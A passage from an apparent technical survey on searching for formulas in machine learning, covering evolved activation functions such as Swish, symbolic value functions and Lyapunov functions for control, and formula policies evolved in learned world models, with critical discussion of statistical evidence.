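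No data set lists the correct outputs of a hidden unit, so a candidate activation function can't be scored by its error against them. The researchers instead put each candidate into every hidden unit of a 28-layer image-recognition network, trained the network from scratch, and used its performance on validation images as the candidate's fitness. The images came from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. To save time, they trained each network for 50 epochs, a quarter of a full training run. Ten generations of 50 functions still took about 2,000 hours on a graphics processor, or roughly four hours per function.

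Ordinary symbolic regression only has to compute a formula's outputs for a table of data, which takes a fraction of a second. Even Hein and colleagues' search for a pole controller could test about a million formulas. At four hours per formula, a search of that size would take one processor more than 450 years.

With only 500 trials, the search has to concentrate quickly on good candidates. Bingham and colleagues chose parents with a probability proportional to e^L, where L is the fitness. If L is accuracy, a function that reaches 90% is only 2.2 times as likely to become a parent as one that reaches 10%, the accuracy of random guessing. The search found better functions sooner when L was the negative of the loss, the error measure that training minimises. A function with a loss of 0.01 is then about 22,000 times as likely to become a parent as one with a loss of 10. With this fitness measure,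 the best validation accuracy rose from 92.2% in the first generation to 93.9% in the tenth.

### Swish beside ReLU

The best-known product of such a search is Swish, which Ramachandran and colleagues at Google Brain presented in 2017. As Nader and Azar (2021), in *Evolution of Activation Functions*, recount, a recurrent network assembled functions from components and learned from rewards which choices worked well. Swish is

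Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(βx), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The constant β can be fixed or trainable. A large β makes Swish almost identical to ReLU, while a β near zero makes it almost a straight line. With β = 1, sigmoid(2) is 0.88, so Swish(2) is 2 × 0.88 = 1.76. Other values follow in the same way:

| x | ReLU(x) | Swish(x) | Slope of ReLU | Slope of Swish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.03 |
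| −2 | 0 | −0.24 | 0 | −0.09 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.27 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.76 | 1 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.97 | 1 | 1.03 |

ReLU and Swish nearly agree far from zero. Their differences near zero matter because gradient descent multiplies each correction by the function's slope as the correction passes back through a unit. With ReLU, an example that makes a unit's sum negative produces no correction to that unit's weights. If the sum is negative for every example, the unit outputs zero and may never recover, a problem called dying ReLU. Swish has a slope of zero only at the bottom of its dip, near x = −1.28, so most negative inputs still produce a small correction. Its slope also changes gradually, whereas ReLU's jumps from 0 to 1. However, Swish requires computing an exponential in every unit.

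On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, replacing ReLU with Swish raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points in a network designed for phones and by 0.6 points in a larger one. The search showed that a program could find a good activation function, but the formula was not entirely new. According to *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Elfwing and colleagues had already introduced the version with β = 1.

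### A function for each task

Bingham and colleagues wanted functions specialised for a particular network and data set. They retrained the 28-layer network many times on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and measured accuracy on test images that the search had never used:

| Activation function | Mean accuracy, with 95% confidence interval | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| arctan(x) · min(x, 0), the best simple tree | 74.2% ± 0.1 | 50 |
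| Best tree from the larger space | 74.0% ± 0.2 | 15 |
| ReLU | 73.2% ± 0.2 | 50 |
| Swish | 49.6% ± 11.6 | 25 |

Swish has a low mean because training stalled in some runs. It was therefore unreliable in this network, although it had helped two others on ImageNet.

The winning formula is a mirror image of ReLU with a rounded corner. It is zero for positive x, and for negative x it equals |x| · arctan(|x|), which soon becomes almost a straight line as x moves away from zero. The mirroring makes no difference, because a network can reverse the signs of its weights. The best tree from the larger space is also zero for positive x and positive for negative x, but it includes redundant pieces such as max(|x|, 0), which is just |x|. Bingham and colleagues think smoothness is probably why their best evolved function beat ReLU.

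They also tested whether a function found for one task works on another. The search on CIFAR-10 with the 28-layer network found tanh(x) · min(x, 0). In a thinner 40-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, this function reached 72.1% accuracy, compared with 71.0% for ReLU and 71.1% for Swish. A separate search on this second task found sigmoid(x) · erf(x), where erf is an S-shaped function, which reached 72.6%. Each figure is the median of five runs. Most of the gain carried over, although the two networks belong to the same family and the data sets are closely related. For large inputs, sigmoid(x) · erf(x) levels off at 1, which designers of deep networks usually avoid because the slope there is close to zero.

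In later work, Bingham and Miikkulainen searched for functions with trainable constants, like β in Swish. They used evolution to find the structure and gradient descent to adjust the constants along with the network's weights.

How well an activation function works can also depend on the network's initial weights. Nader and Azar therefore evolved pairs of an activation function and one of 11 standard schemes for drawing the random initial weights, but did not evolve the weights themselves. Crossover first swapped the schemes of two parents, then exchanged branches between their function trees. They evolved a population of 100 pairs for 50 generations on each of ten data sets, then compared the best functions with ReLU and two of its relatives over 30 runs. They report favourable results. But the search optimised the function and scheme together, so a fair test of the function alone would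 give ReLU the same choice of schemes.

### Cheaper ways to test a candidate

The simplest way to save computation is to search with a small network and use the result in a larger one. In *The Quest for the Golden Activation Function*, Basirat and Roth (2018) evolved functions for CIFAR-10 in a 38-layer network and then tested them in a 56-layer one. Each function had one formula for negative inputs and another for positive ones. The highest accuracy, 93.13%, came from HardELiSH, which Basirat and Roth had designed by hand and included among the starting candidates. The best new combination reached 93.02%. The dissertation *Optimizing Neural Networks through Activation Function Discovery and Automatic Weight Initialization* (2023) therefore classifies this search as one that did not improve on the hand-designed functions.

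Another way is to use a surrogate, which predicts a candidate's performance without training a network with it. Bingham and Miikkulainen first trained three kinds of image network with each of 2,913 activation functions and recorded the accuracies. They then described each function by its outputs and by numbers derived from the untrained network's Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small changes in the weights affect the network's predictions. For a new function, the surrogate averaged the accuracies of the three most similar recorded functions, giving closer matches more weight.

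The surrogate made it possible to search 425,896 functions for larger problems. The researchers took the nine best functions from three searches and tried them in a 50-layer network on ImageNet, where eight beat ReLU in the median of three runs. Another search found that an S-shaped function worked best in a network that combines convolutions with attention, again contrary to the usual preference for functions like ReLU. The surrogate takes little compute to use, but collecting the data behind it required 8,739 training runs, so it saves compute overall only when people reuse it for many searches.

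### When a language model writes the function

In the newest searches, a language model proposes candidate functions as code, so researchers do not have to list the operators in advance. Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions*, used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models rewrite programs and an automatic test scores the results. The search started from ReLU alone, and a candidate could be any Python function within a fixed computing budget.

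The tests used a small network, with three layers of 64 units, trained for only 50 steps on a synthetic function such as a polynomial or an equation from physics. The fitness was the network's error outside the training range. For example, a network trained on inputs between 0 and 0.5 was tested on inputs between 0.5 and 1. This search therefore rewarded extrapolation, whereas earlier searches had rewarded accuracy on data similar to the training data.

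The search soon rediscovered known functions, including Swish and GELU. GELU multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal random number is below x, and its curve closely resembles Swish. Next came variations on these, such as

GELU-Sinc(x) = GELU(x) · (1 + sin(πx) / (2πx)),

which adds ripples near zero. Later candidates used statistics of the whole batch, the group of examples that a network processes together. One of these, the Turbulent function, had the lowest error of the six functions that the paper compares most closely on the synthetic data. Vitvitskyi and colleagues then tried the functions in standard networks:

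| Function | Synthetic test error (thousandths) | CIFAR-10 | Algorithm tasks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulent | 29.8 | 88.6% | 83.3% | 61.0% |
| GELU-Sinc | 68.7 | 94.8% | 88.7% | 73.9% |
| GELU | 78.8 | 94.8% | 87.4% | 74.5% |
| ReLU | 93.1 | 94.7% | 86.2% | 73.5% |

In the algorithm tasks, a network learned to imitate procedures such as sorting on inputs of up to 16 items and was then tested on inputs of 64 items. GELU-Sinc did best, which supports the idea that a search on small extrapolation problems can find functions that help on larger ones. But it beat GELU, which people designed in 2016, by only 1.3 points, and it did slightly worse than GELU on ImageNet. The scores have no measure of variation between seeds, so such small differences are hard to interpret.

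The small tests were also easy to exploit. One very elaborate function had almost no error on the synthetic data but reached 22.9% on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet it was no better than guessing. Vitvitskyi and colleagues conclude that the most useful functions appear partway through the search, before the candidates start to fit the peculiarities of the small tests. Finding that point still requires trying several candidates on real tasks.

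Researchers have also used language models to generate activation functions for reinforcement learning. In *Evolving RL*, Nadimpalli, Chirra and colleagues (2025) combined a language model with genetic programming and reported average improvements of 37.25% on MinAtar, a set of simplified video games, and 28.3% on Brax, a set of simulated movement tasks. These are relative changes in score, so they can't be compared with the percentage points of accuracy above. Scores in reinforcement learning tend to vary widely between seeds, so repeated runs are especially important.

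### How much of the gain is luck?

The CIFAR-100 results show why repeated runs matter. ReLU's confidence interval of ±0.2 over 50 runs implies that individual runs typically differed from their average by about 0.7 points. The best simple tree, arctan(x) · min(x, 0), beat ReLU by 1.0 point. Bingham and colleagues established this difference convincingly by running each function 50 times, but someone who ran each once might see the wrong one win perhaps one time in ten. Differences of 0.1 points, like the one between HardELiSH and the best evolved combination, mean very little without repeated runs.

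The winning function's score in the search is also likely to be too high, because the best of hundreds of candidates is partly lucky. Only fresh test data can correct this. Bingham and colleagues kept their test images out of the search, while Basirat and Roth included test performance in the fitness score that guided theirs.

Winter and Teahan (2025), in *Task-Specific Activation Functions for Neuroevolution using Grammatical Evolution*, did the same on much smaller data sets. In grammatical evolution, each candidate is a list of whole numbers, here 30. Each number selects the next rule from a grammar, and the rules build a formula that is always valid. The search evolved a separate activation function for each layer of networks that classified medical records and sonar signals. Each hidden layer had eight units. Winter and Teahan report improvements over ReLU of 2.4% to 9.4% in F1, a score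 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

There are reasons to doubt these gains. The fitness was the validation accuracy multiplied by the F1 score on the test data, which left no fresh data for the final comparison. The sonar test set had only 52 examples, so one changed prediction moves the accuracy by almost two percentage points. The paper also prints identical F1 scores for ReLU and the evolved functions on all four data sets, so its tables do not show the improvement the text describes.

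The searches have found functions that beat ReLU by about a point on image classification, and the better experiments show that the gain isn't due to chance. Some of these functions also work in other networks. The evidence that they help large networks comes mostly from Swish, which many language models now use. Those models usually combine Swish with a gate, which multiplies two sets of units together, so their success doesn't show how much Swish itself helps. New functions also have to beat GELU and Swish, and the evidence that they do is much weaker than the evidence that they beat ReLU.

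### Losses and optimisers

The same method can find other formulas used in training. Bingham and colleagues mention a loss function, evolved by Gonzalez and Miikkulainen, that led to faster training and higher accuracy than the standard one. Lion, published in 2023 by Chen and colleagues at Google, is an optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. The researchers found it through an evolutionary search over short programs, which they scored by training small networks and then simplified. For each weight, Lion computes 0.9m + 0.1g with its usual settings, where g is the present gradient and m is a running average of past gradients, and uses only the sign of the result. If m is −0.001 and g is 0.002, the result is −0.0007, so the weight goes up by one fixed step. Adam, the most common optimiser, also keeps a running average of squared gradients, so Lion needs less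 memory. Chen and colleagues reported better image classifiers than with Adam, especially when training used large batches. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search that uses language models to find update rules for reinforcement learning.

### What a readable activation function explains

An activation function's formula can explain some things about training. The table for Swish shows why a unit with negative inputs can still learn. The code of the Turbulent function shows that it uses the mean and spread of the whole batch, so a network's answer for one photograph can depend on which others it processes at the same time. Vitvitskyi and colleagues had expected such functions to transfer poorly for this reason.

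The explanations that language models write are less dependable. AlphaEvolve was instructed to give a theoretical justification for every proposal, so every function came with one. According to the comments on GELU(x) + 0.1 · sin(x), for example, the sine can help training escape poor solutions. Vitvitskyi and colleagues call the validity of such rationales questionable and treat them as hypotheses to test. The functions are also not always short. The one that failed on ImageNet has 18 named constants, and its comments describe chaotic states and waves of disruption.

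Even the simplest activation function explains little about what a particular network does. If the function has no trainable constants, training doesn't change it. When an image classifier goes from guessing to recognising most photographs, all of that change is in its weights.

Two Swish units are enough to show this. Let one receive x and the other −x. If the next layer adds their outputs, the network computes

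Swish(x) + Swish(−x) = x · tanh(x/2),

a smooth version of the absolute value. If it subtracts the second output from the first, the result is exactly x. At x = −2, the two networks return 1.52 and −2. They differ in a single weight, which is 1 in one network and −1 in the other, and nobody could tell them apart by studying Swish. The 28-layer network of Bingham and colleagues has tens of millions of weights.

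## Can a value function be written as a formula?

A value function is a complete component, unlike an activation function, so replacing it with a formula leaves no weights. The expression contains everything the search has learned about which states are good. Kubalík and colleagues tried this on four small control problems. Earlier researchers had fitted formulas to existing value functions, but the group knew of no one who had used symbolic regression to construct the value function itself.

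Constructing one is harder because there is no list of correct values to fit. The search has only the Bellman equation, which ties each state's value to that of the next state. The researchers chose a grid of states and a short list of actions, tried every action at every state in a simulator, and recorded the rewards and next states. For a pendulum with 961 states and 11 actions, this makes 10,571 transitions. Each candidate formula had the form

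V(x) = β₁φ₁(x) + β₂φ₂(x) + …,

where x is the state. Genetic programming evolved the expressions φ, and least squares, the usual method for fitting a line to data, set the weights β. The building blocks were plus, minus, times, square, cube and the "bent identity", a slightly bent line whose formula contains √(x² + 1).

### Solving the Bellman equation directly

The most obvious method is to score each candidate by how badly it violates the Bellman equation. The fitness, which the search minimises, is the average over all states of

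[ max over u of (r + γV(x′)) − V(x) ]²,

where u is an action, r its reward and x′ the next state. The trouble is that the unknown function V stands on both sides of the minus sign.

Adjusting a candidate value function to satisfy the Bellman equation also changes the target it has to match. Suppose a counter stands on a number line, and each action u moves it by −1, 0 or 1, so x′ = x + u. The reward is −|x′|, so zero is the best position, and the discount factor is 0.9. The candidate V(x) = −|x| gives −3 at x = 3. The best action there is a step to 2, so the right side of the Bellman equation is −2 + 0.9 × (−2) = −3.8. The search could try to close this gap with a steeper formula, since −1.27|x| gives about −3.8 at x = 3. But that change also lowers the value at x = 2 to about −2.53, which moves the target at x = 3 to about −4.28.

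Kubalík and colleagues suspect that this circular relation makes the direct method so hard for symbolic regression. Their two other methods each keep part of the equation fixed.

### Symbolic value iteration

Symbolic value iteration works in rounds and computes the targets from the previous round's formula. In round ℓ, the target for state x is

t(x) = max over u of (r + γVℓ₋₁(x′)),

and the fitness of a new formula is the average of [t(x) − Vℓ(x)]². The old formula Vℓ₋₁ is already known, so every target is a plain number before the search begins. Each round is therefore an ordinary regression problem, with a table of states on one side and a table of numbers on the other.

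For the counter, the first round can start from V₀ = 0 everywhere, so each target is the best immediate reward. From 3, the best step leads to 2 and earns −2, so the first target at 3 is −2. If the first formula fits its targets exactly, it gives −1 at x = 2, and the second target at 3 is −2 + 0.9 × (−1) = −2.9.

| x | First target | Second target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −2 | −2.9 |

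Symbolic regression then looks for a formula that fits these pairs. The formula 0.1 + 0.35x − 0.45x² passes through all three second-round targets, but it gives 0.1 at x = 0, where the correct value is 0. In the third round, the target at x = 1 would therefore be 0.09 instead of 0, so a small error at one state has spread to its neighbour. A table with a separate entry for each state would avoid this, because changing one entry does not affect the others. A formula from a later round can be worse than one from an earlier round, so the researchers kept the formulas from all rounds and picked the best afterwards.

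### Symbolic policy iteration

Symbolic policy iteration holds the actions still. It uses the old formula to find the best action at each state and records the reward r* and next state x* that follow. The fitness of the new formula is the average of

[ r* − (V(x) − γV(x*)) ]².

The new function still appears twice, but the maximum has gone, and r* is a fixed number for the search to match.

With V₀ = 0, the counter's best action is always a step towards zero. The new formula should therefore satisfy V(1) − 0.9V(0) = 0, V(2) − 0.9V(1) = −1 and V(3) − 0.9V(2) = −2. At zero the counter can stay put without penalty, so V(0) = 0, and V(1), V(2) and V(3) are 0, −1 and −2.9. Policy iteration reaches these values in one round, while value iteration took two. It also converged faster in the experiments, where the researchers gave it 30 rounds instead of 50.

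### Four control problems

In the first problem, a controller had to bring an electric motor to a set speed despite friction. In the second, it had to swing up a one-link pendulum and balance it, using a motor too weak to lift it in one swing. The third used a pendulum with two links and a motor at each joint. In the fourth, the controller had to use two electromagnets to pull a steel ball along a rail to a chosen position.

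The researchers ran each method 30 times on each problem with each of two search programs. Single Node Genetic Programming (SNGP) changes one connection at a time in a shared web of nodes, and Multi-Gene Genetic Programming (MGGP) evolves several trees and adds them up. The table shows how many of the 30 runs found a formula that led the controller to the goal from every test state, with the controller still there at the end.

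| Problem | Search program | Direct method | Policy iteration | Value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor with friction | SNGP | 11 | 22 | 30 |
| | MGGP | 0 | 28 | 30 |
| One-link pendulum | SNGP | 0 | 27 | 28 |
| | MGGP | 0 | 17 | 29 |
| Two-link pendulum | SNGP | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| | MGGP | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Magnetic ball | SNGP | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| | MGGP | 5 | 16 | 4 |

The direct method did well only on the magnetic ball. Kubalík and colleagues explain that a rough value function is good enough there, whereas the one-link pendulum needs very precise values in certain regions. They also conclude that the two search programs performed about equally well, with SNGP slightly ahead on two problems, but the gap was large for value iteration on the magnetic ball, at 30 runs to 4. Finding a formula evidently depends on the details of the search as well as on the method.

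The two-link pendulum shows the limits of the approach. At best, 5 of 30 runs succeeded fully, and a single run took up to about 24 hours on a desktop computer. The pendulum's state has four variables, and a grid with 11 points for each has 14,641 states. Running time grows in proportion to the number of states, so the same grid with six variables would take about 121 times as long, or four months per run. The researchers hope to avoid this by choosing the states more cleverly.

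Even so, the formulas did better on this problem than the numerical baseline, a value function that stores a number at each grid point and interpolates between them. The baseline controller reached the goal from only 3 of 13 starting states. In a typical run of value iteration, the best formula reached it from about 7 with SNGP and 9 with MGGP. The researchers attribute the baseline's poor result to its coarse grid. They also tested a formula on a real one-link pendulum, where it swung the weight up almost as efficiently as possible.

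### Low Bellman error, poor control

Kubalík and colleagues found that a value function that nearly satisfied the Bellman equation did not necessarily control well. On the one-link pendulum with SNGP, the direct method reached a median Bellman error of 0.48, lower than the 0.62 of value iteration. But no run of the direct method reached the goal from any starting state, while 28 runs of value iteration reached it from all of them. On the magnetic ball with MGGP, the direct method had an error of 0.004 and 5 successful runs, while policy iteration had an error of 15.74 and 16 successful runs.

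Part of the reason is that the controller only compares actions. Adding 50 to the value of every state changes no comparison, so the controller behaves as before. But with the discount factor of 0.95 used in these experiments, the two sides of the Bellman equation differ by an extra 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 at every state. Similarly, when the formula −|x| is used for the counter, the two sides differ by 0.8 at x = 3, but the formula still leads to the right step from every position.

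A useless function can also have a fairly low Bellman error. A formula that gave every state of the one-link pendulum the same value, about −31, would contain no information about where to go. Its error would still be only roughly 0.9, because the reward depends only on the angle and never varies by more than about 3. The direct method with MGGP had a median error of 0.78, not much better than this constant function.

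The numerical baseline on the two-link pendulum is the most extreme case, with an error of 0.000008 but success from only 3 of 13 starting states. The error was measured only on the training states, which were probably the grid points where the baseline stores its values. The baseline interpolates between those points, and its values there may be much less accurate.

The return isn't a reliable measure of success on this problem either. The baseline reached the goal far less often than a typical run of value iteration with SNGP, yet its average return was slightly better (−80.9 compared with −81.8). Each step lasted 0.01 seconds, so with a discount factor of 0.95, a reward received after one second has less than 1% of its full weight. The simulations lasted ten seconds, so whether the links ended up balanced had almost no effect on the return.

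### Scoring a formula by its choices

Members of the same group had already studied the difference between fitting values accurately and choosing the right actions. In *Symbolic Method for Deriving Policy in Reinforcement Learning*, Alibekov, Kubalík and Babuška (2016) started from a numerical value function and looked for a smooth formula to replace it. Interpolation leaves small ridges and dips in a numerical value function, and near the goal these can make a controller switch rapidly back and forth or circle without ever arriving. A smooth formula would remove the ridges, but one fitted by ordinary regression can match the overall shape and still miss a small feature that the correct action depends on.

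They therefore scored each formula by which actions it ranked first. At each training state, the original value function determined which action was best. A formula received a penalty of 1 whenever it ranked a wrong action first, and a penalty of between 1 and 1.1 whenever it failed to rank a best action first. Mistakes close to the goal counted for more. The formula only had to put the next states in the right order, so it did not have to satisfy the Bellman equation.

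The best formulas chose correctly at almost 90% of the training states on both test problems, a one-link pendulum and a magnetic ball. These are the average returns over 50 simulations:

| Controller | Pendulum | Magnetic ball |
|---|---|---|
| Original value function | −642 | −107 |
| Formula alone | −2,452 | −80 |
| Formula, with the original as a fallback | −602 | −78 |
| The same, with a finer list of actions | −588 | −71 |

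The formula alone outperformed the original value function on the magnetic ball but failed badly on the pendulum, because two of the states it got wrong were near the upright position, where a mistake prevents the pendulum from reaching the goal. The fallback fixed this by using the formula only where it had got the nearest training state right, and the original value function elsewhere. That controller performs well, but to understand it a reader would need the formula, the table of stored values and a map showing where each applies.

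Ranking the next states is enough only if the reward depends on the state an action leads to, not on the action itself. A designer therefore can't penalise heavy or jerky use of the motor. On the magnetic ball, the currents still switched rapidly even though the ball moved more smoothly.

### A formula with 100 parameters

Kubalík and colleagues printed only one formula in full, the one for the one-link pendulum. It has 100 parameters, while the numerical baseline has 961. They also cite two neural networks that estimate values for the same task: a small one with 3,791 parameters and one from DDPG, a standard deep reinforcement learning method, with 122,101. The formula for the magnetic ball has 77 parameters, compared with 3,941 and 123,001 for the corresponding networks.

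The 2019 version of the paper describes the value functions as "human-readable". The pendulum formula is a sum of 16 terms, and some of them do make sense. One is

−2√((x₁ − 3.1)² + 1),

where x₁ is the angle. The upright position is at π, or about 3.14, so this term is highest when the pendulum is nearly upright. But another term is

0.000017 · (10x₂ − 12x₁ + 47) · (0.043x₂ − 3.5x₁ + 11)³,

where x₂ is the angular velocity, and it is hard to see what this product could mean physically. The terms also work against each other. In the upright position, the four largest are about 23, −18.3, −14.5 and 11.2, which nearly cancel. A reader who understands one term still knows little about the total, and would probably learn more from a plot of the surface, which is just as easy to draw for the numerical baseline.

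The abstract of the 2021 journal version no longer uses the word "human-readable". Instead, Kubalík and colleagues call the value functions compact, mathematically tractable and easy to plug into other algorithms. This claim is easier to defend, because a program can differentiate a formula with 100 parameters or evaluate it quickly even if no one understands it.

The claim about neural networks also changed. The 2019 version reports that the formulas match or outperform neural networks while using far fewer parameters, but its control results compare the formulas only with the numerical baseline. On the one-link pendulum, the median return of value iteration was about −10, slightly worse than the baseline's −9.3. According to the 2021 abstract, the method outperforms a neural one, a claim that the parameter counts could not support.

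### From values to actions

At every time step, a controller that uses a value function must predict the next state for each action with a transition model, then pick the action with the highest r + γV(x′). For the magnetic ball, the controller compared 25 combinations of currents every 0.01 seconds, which required 2,500 predictions per second. To work out by hand which way the pendulum's motor will push, a person must predict 11 next states, put each into the 16-term formula and compare the results. The transition model can also be a formula, as in Derner, Kubalík and colleagues (2020), *Constructing parsimonious analytic models for dynamic systems via symbolic regression*, but the actions still have to be compared.

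Using a value function to choose actions is also inconvenient for engineers. Kubalík, Alibekov and Babuška (2017), in *Optimal Control via Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Policy Approximation*, point out that the controller has to run the model, and that if it chooses from a list of actions, it can't use any others. They therefore fitted a second kind of formula that gives the action directly. On a robot arm with one joint, this formula performed at least as well as the numerical policy and moved the arm with much smoother commands.

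### Formulas that prove stability

For a related kind of function, a formula has an advantage that doesn't depend on anyone reading it. A Lyapunov function shows that a system will settle at a resting point, much as the energy of a marble in a bowl falls until the marble lies still at the bottom. Suppose the system moves according to ẋ = f(x), where ẋ is the rate of change of the state, and rests at x = 0. A smooth function L is a Lyapunov function if, throughout some region around zero,

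- L(0) = 0,
- L(x) > 0 everywhere else, and
- the rate of change of L along the motion, ∇L(x)·f(x), is negative everywhere except at zero.

If such a function exists, the resting point is asymptotically stable, which means a system that starts close enough to it stays close and eventually settles there.

For the system ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₁ − x₂, the function L = x₁² + x₂² changes at the rate 2x₁ẋ₁ + 2x₂ẋ₂. Substituting the two equations cancels the x₁x₂ terms and leaves −2x₁² − 2x₂², which is negative everywhere except at zero. This calculation covers every starting state, whereas the simulations of the two-link pendulum covered 13.

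Finding L is the hard part, and as with value functions, there are no correct outputs to fit. Mitrai and Tang (2026), in *A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery*, note that researchers have often used neural networks for this. Training usually only penalises violations of the conditions, so the network may break them even on its own training data. Checking the conditions over the whole region afterwards can take a lot of computation.

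Their own method searches over expression trees of a fixed depth. A yes-or-no variable for each operator at each node records whether that operator is there. The conditions on L become constraints at the recorded states, such as that L must be at least as large as the squared distance from zero and must fall by a minimum amount from each recorded state to the next. A branch-and-bound solver works through the possible trees, discarding whole groups that it can show to contain nothing better, a guarantee that genetic programming doesn't offer. Whenever the solver finds a tree that satisfies the constraints on the data, the program checks the conditions over the entire region, stopping if they hold and continuing the search if they don't. The drawbacks of this exact search are that it needs a variable for every node at every data point and assumes data without noise.

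*SLyM* (Fu, Li and You, 2026) uses a language model to propose the structure of a Lyapunov function L, drawing on what the model has learned about known Lyapunov functions. It then finds the coefficients with a convex program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve reliably. This is possible because the conditions on L are linear in the coefficients when L is a weighted sum of known terms. Fu, Li and You report better results on all their benchmarks than neural methods, other generative methods and sum-of-squares optimisation, the standard technique for polynomial systems.

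A proof of this kind applies to the equations, which a real machine may not follow exactly. It also shows only that the system settles, not that it settles quickly or earns a high return.

Alibekov and colleagues compare a value function to a Lyapunov function, because the controller always steers towards higher values. Kubalík and colleagues left stability analysis of their formulas to future work, and it may be difficult. Their controller can jump from one voltage to another between neighbouring states, so no single smooth equation describes the motion. Discounting is another obstacle. When all rewards are penalties, the Bellman equation implies that the value rises from one step to the next only if the present penalty is more than (1 − γ) times the total discounted penalty still to come. With γ = 0.95, that threshold is 5%. A pendulum that swings past the top and has to come round again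 incurs almost no penalty as it passes, so even a perfect value function can fall there.

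## Can a formula policy be evolved inside a learned model?

A finished formula policy needs no model, unlike a controller that uses a value function. The search for the formula does need one, because most candidates are bad and each must be tested. Hein and colleagues' method, genetic programming for reinforcement learning (GPRL), tests them in a learned world model.

The researchers worked at Siemens and had machines such as wind and gas turbines in mind. At the lowest level, controllers designed by engineers keep these machines safe and stable. The level above usually follows a default strategy based on the experience of the people who maintain the plant, because equations for the whole plant are hard or impossible to write down. But the plant records data, and GPRL learns from that data alone, so no bad policy has to run on the plant. Engineers can also check the resulting rule before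 using it on the machine.

Engineers already trust short rules. Hein, Limmer and Runkler (2020), in *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning*, cite a 2002 survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, which found that 97% were PID controllers. A PID controller adds three terms, which depend on the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. Operators also have a say in what runs on their plant, and *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) lists their acceptance, alongside good performance, as a requirement for deployment.

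### From recorded data to a choice of formulas

GPRL starts from records that each contain a state, an action, the next state and the reward. Any policy, even a random one, can produce them if it takes enough different actions in enough different states. For the pole task, Hein and colleagues recorded 10,000 transitions under random pushes, in runs of 100 steps that started from many angles and positions.

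They then trained the world model, which for this task consisted of one neural network for each of the four state variables and another for the reward. Each had three hidden layers of ten units. The state-variable networks predicted the change in a variable instead of its new value, which the researchers had found more accurate on many problems. This makes sense for the pole, because its angle barely changes in 0.025 seconds, so a network that just repeated the old angle would have a small error but be useless for control.

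At each simulated step, the program computes the formula's action, uses the networks to predict the resulting changes in the state, and adds them to the current state. At 100,000 steps per formula, a search that tests about a million formulas takes roughly 100 billion steps. Running the same steps on a physical cart would take about 79 years.

An expert then picks a formula from the Pareto front. Hein and colleagues suggest running the search several times and comparing the results. On the pole task, the formulas from ten runs used the same variables, with the same ratios between their coefficients. They often differed only in a factor that multiplied the whole expression.

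### The same search, used for copying

The paper mainly compares GPRL with distillation. For each task, the researchers trained one neural policy in the same world model and used genetic programming to copy it. The copying searches had ten times as many formulas per generation as the GPRL searches, so they did not lack candidates.

A formula that copies a neural policy with a small average error can still be a bad controller. Suppose a deviation x grows by 10% per step unless the controller adds a correction u, so the next x is 1.1x + u. The neural policy uses u = −0.3x, which shrinks the deviation by 20% per step. One formula copies this with a constant error of 0.02, and under its control the deviation settles at 0.1, which is harmless. Another formula copies the policy perfectly for deviations up to 0.5 and applies no correction beyond that. If only 1% of the recorded states lie beyond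 0.5, all at about 0.6, its average error is 0.01 × 0.18 = 0.0018, less than a tenth of the first formula's error. But a deviation that starts at 0.6 grows to about 4 after 20 steps.

The network's function may also be hard to write as a short formula. If pushes of 7 and 9 newtons both save the pole, the return hardly depends on which one the network uses, so training does little to make the choice a simple function of the state. The formula copying the network must still match these choices, so part of its limited length goes to details that don't matter. On the pole task, results varied much more across the ten copying runs than across the ten GPRL runs. Hein and colleagues take this as a sign that the neural policy was highly nonlinear.

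Later work uses both approaches, including for policies written as short programs. According to *Code to Control* (2026), a method called PIRL trains a neural policy, then uses it to guide a search over programs. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) searches directly for programs that control game characters, without a neural policy.

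### Mountain car and cart-pole

In the mountain car task, a car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up the hill on its right, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. Each step incurs a penalty of 1 until the car reaches the top. In the world model, the neural policy had a total discounted penalty, or negative return, of 41.0, and formulas of complexity 5 or more had a median penalty of 41.8. With the discount factor of 0.985, these penalties correspond to journeys of about 63 and 65 steps, if all journeys are equally long.

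Even a single-node formula got the car to the top. It sets the force equal to the car's velocity, so the engine always pushes in the direction of motion. This adds energy, and the car swings higher each time until it gets over the hill. Longer formulas only got it there sooner. Copying worked almost as well here as direct search, which was slightly better on average at every complexity.

On the pole task, the network's penalty in the world model was 27.1, and the median for formulas of complexity 13 or more was 27.5 or lower. Formulas with a complexity below 5 did much worse. (These penalties can't be in the units of the printed reward. A pole that stayed up for all 100 steps without ever reaching the goal region would collect a penalty of only about 3.2, and Hein and colleagues call 27.1 successful. The numbers are probably on another scale, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

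The ranking changed when the researchers tested the policies on the true dynamics, the simulator that had produced the data. There, the median formula beat the network at complexity 11 and above. The copied formulas had higher penalties than the directly evolved ones at almost every complexity, and their results varied more.

In the 2020 paper, Hein and colleagues print a formula that GPRL found for this task:

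force = 6.98θ + 2θ' + ρ + 0.94ρ',

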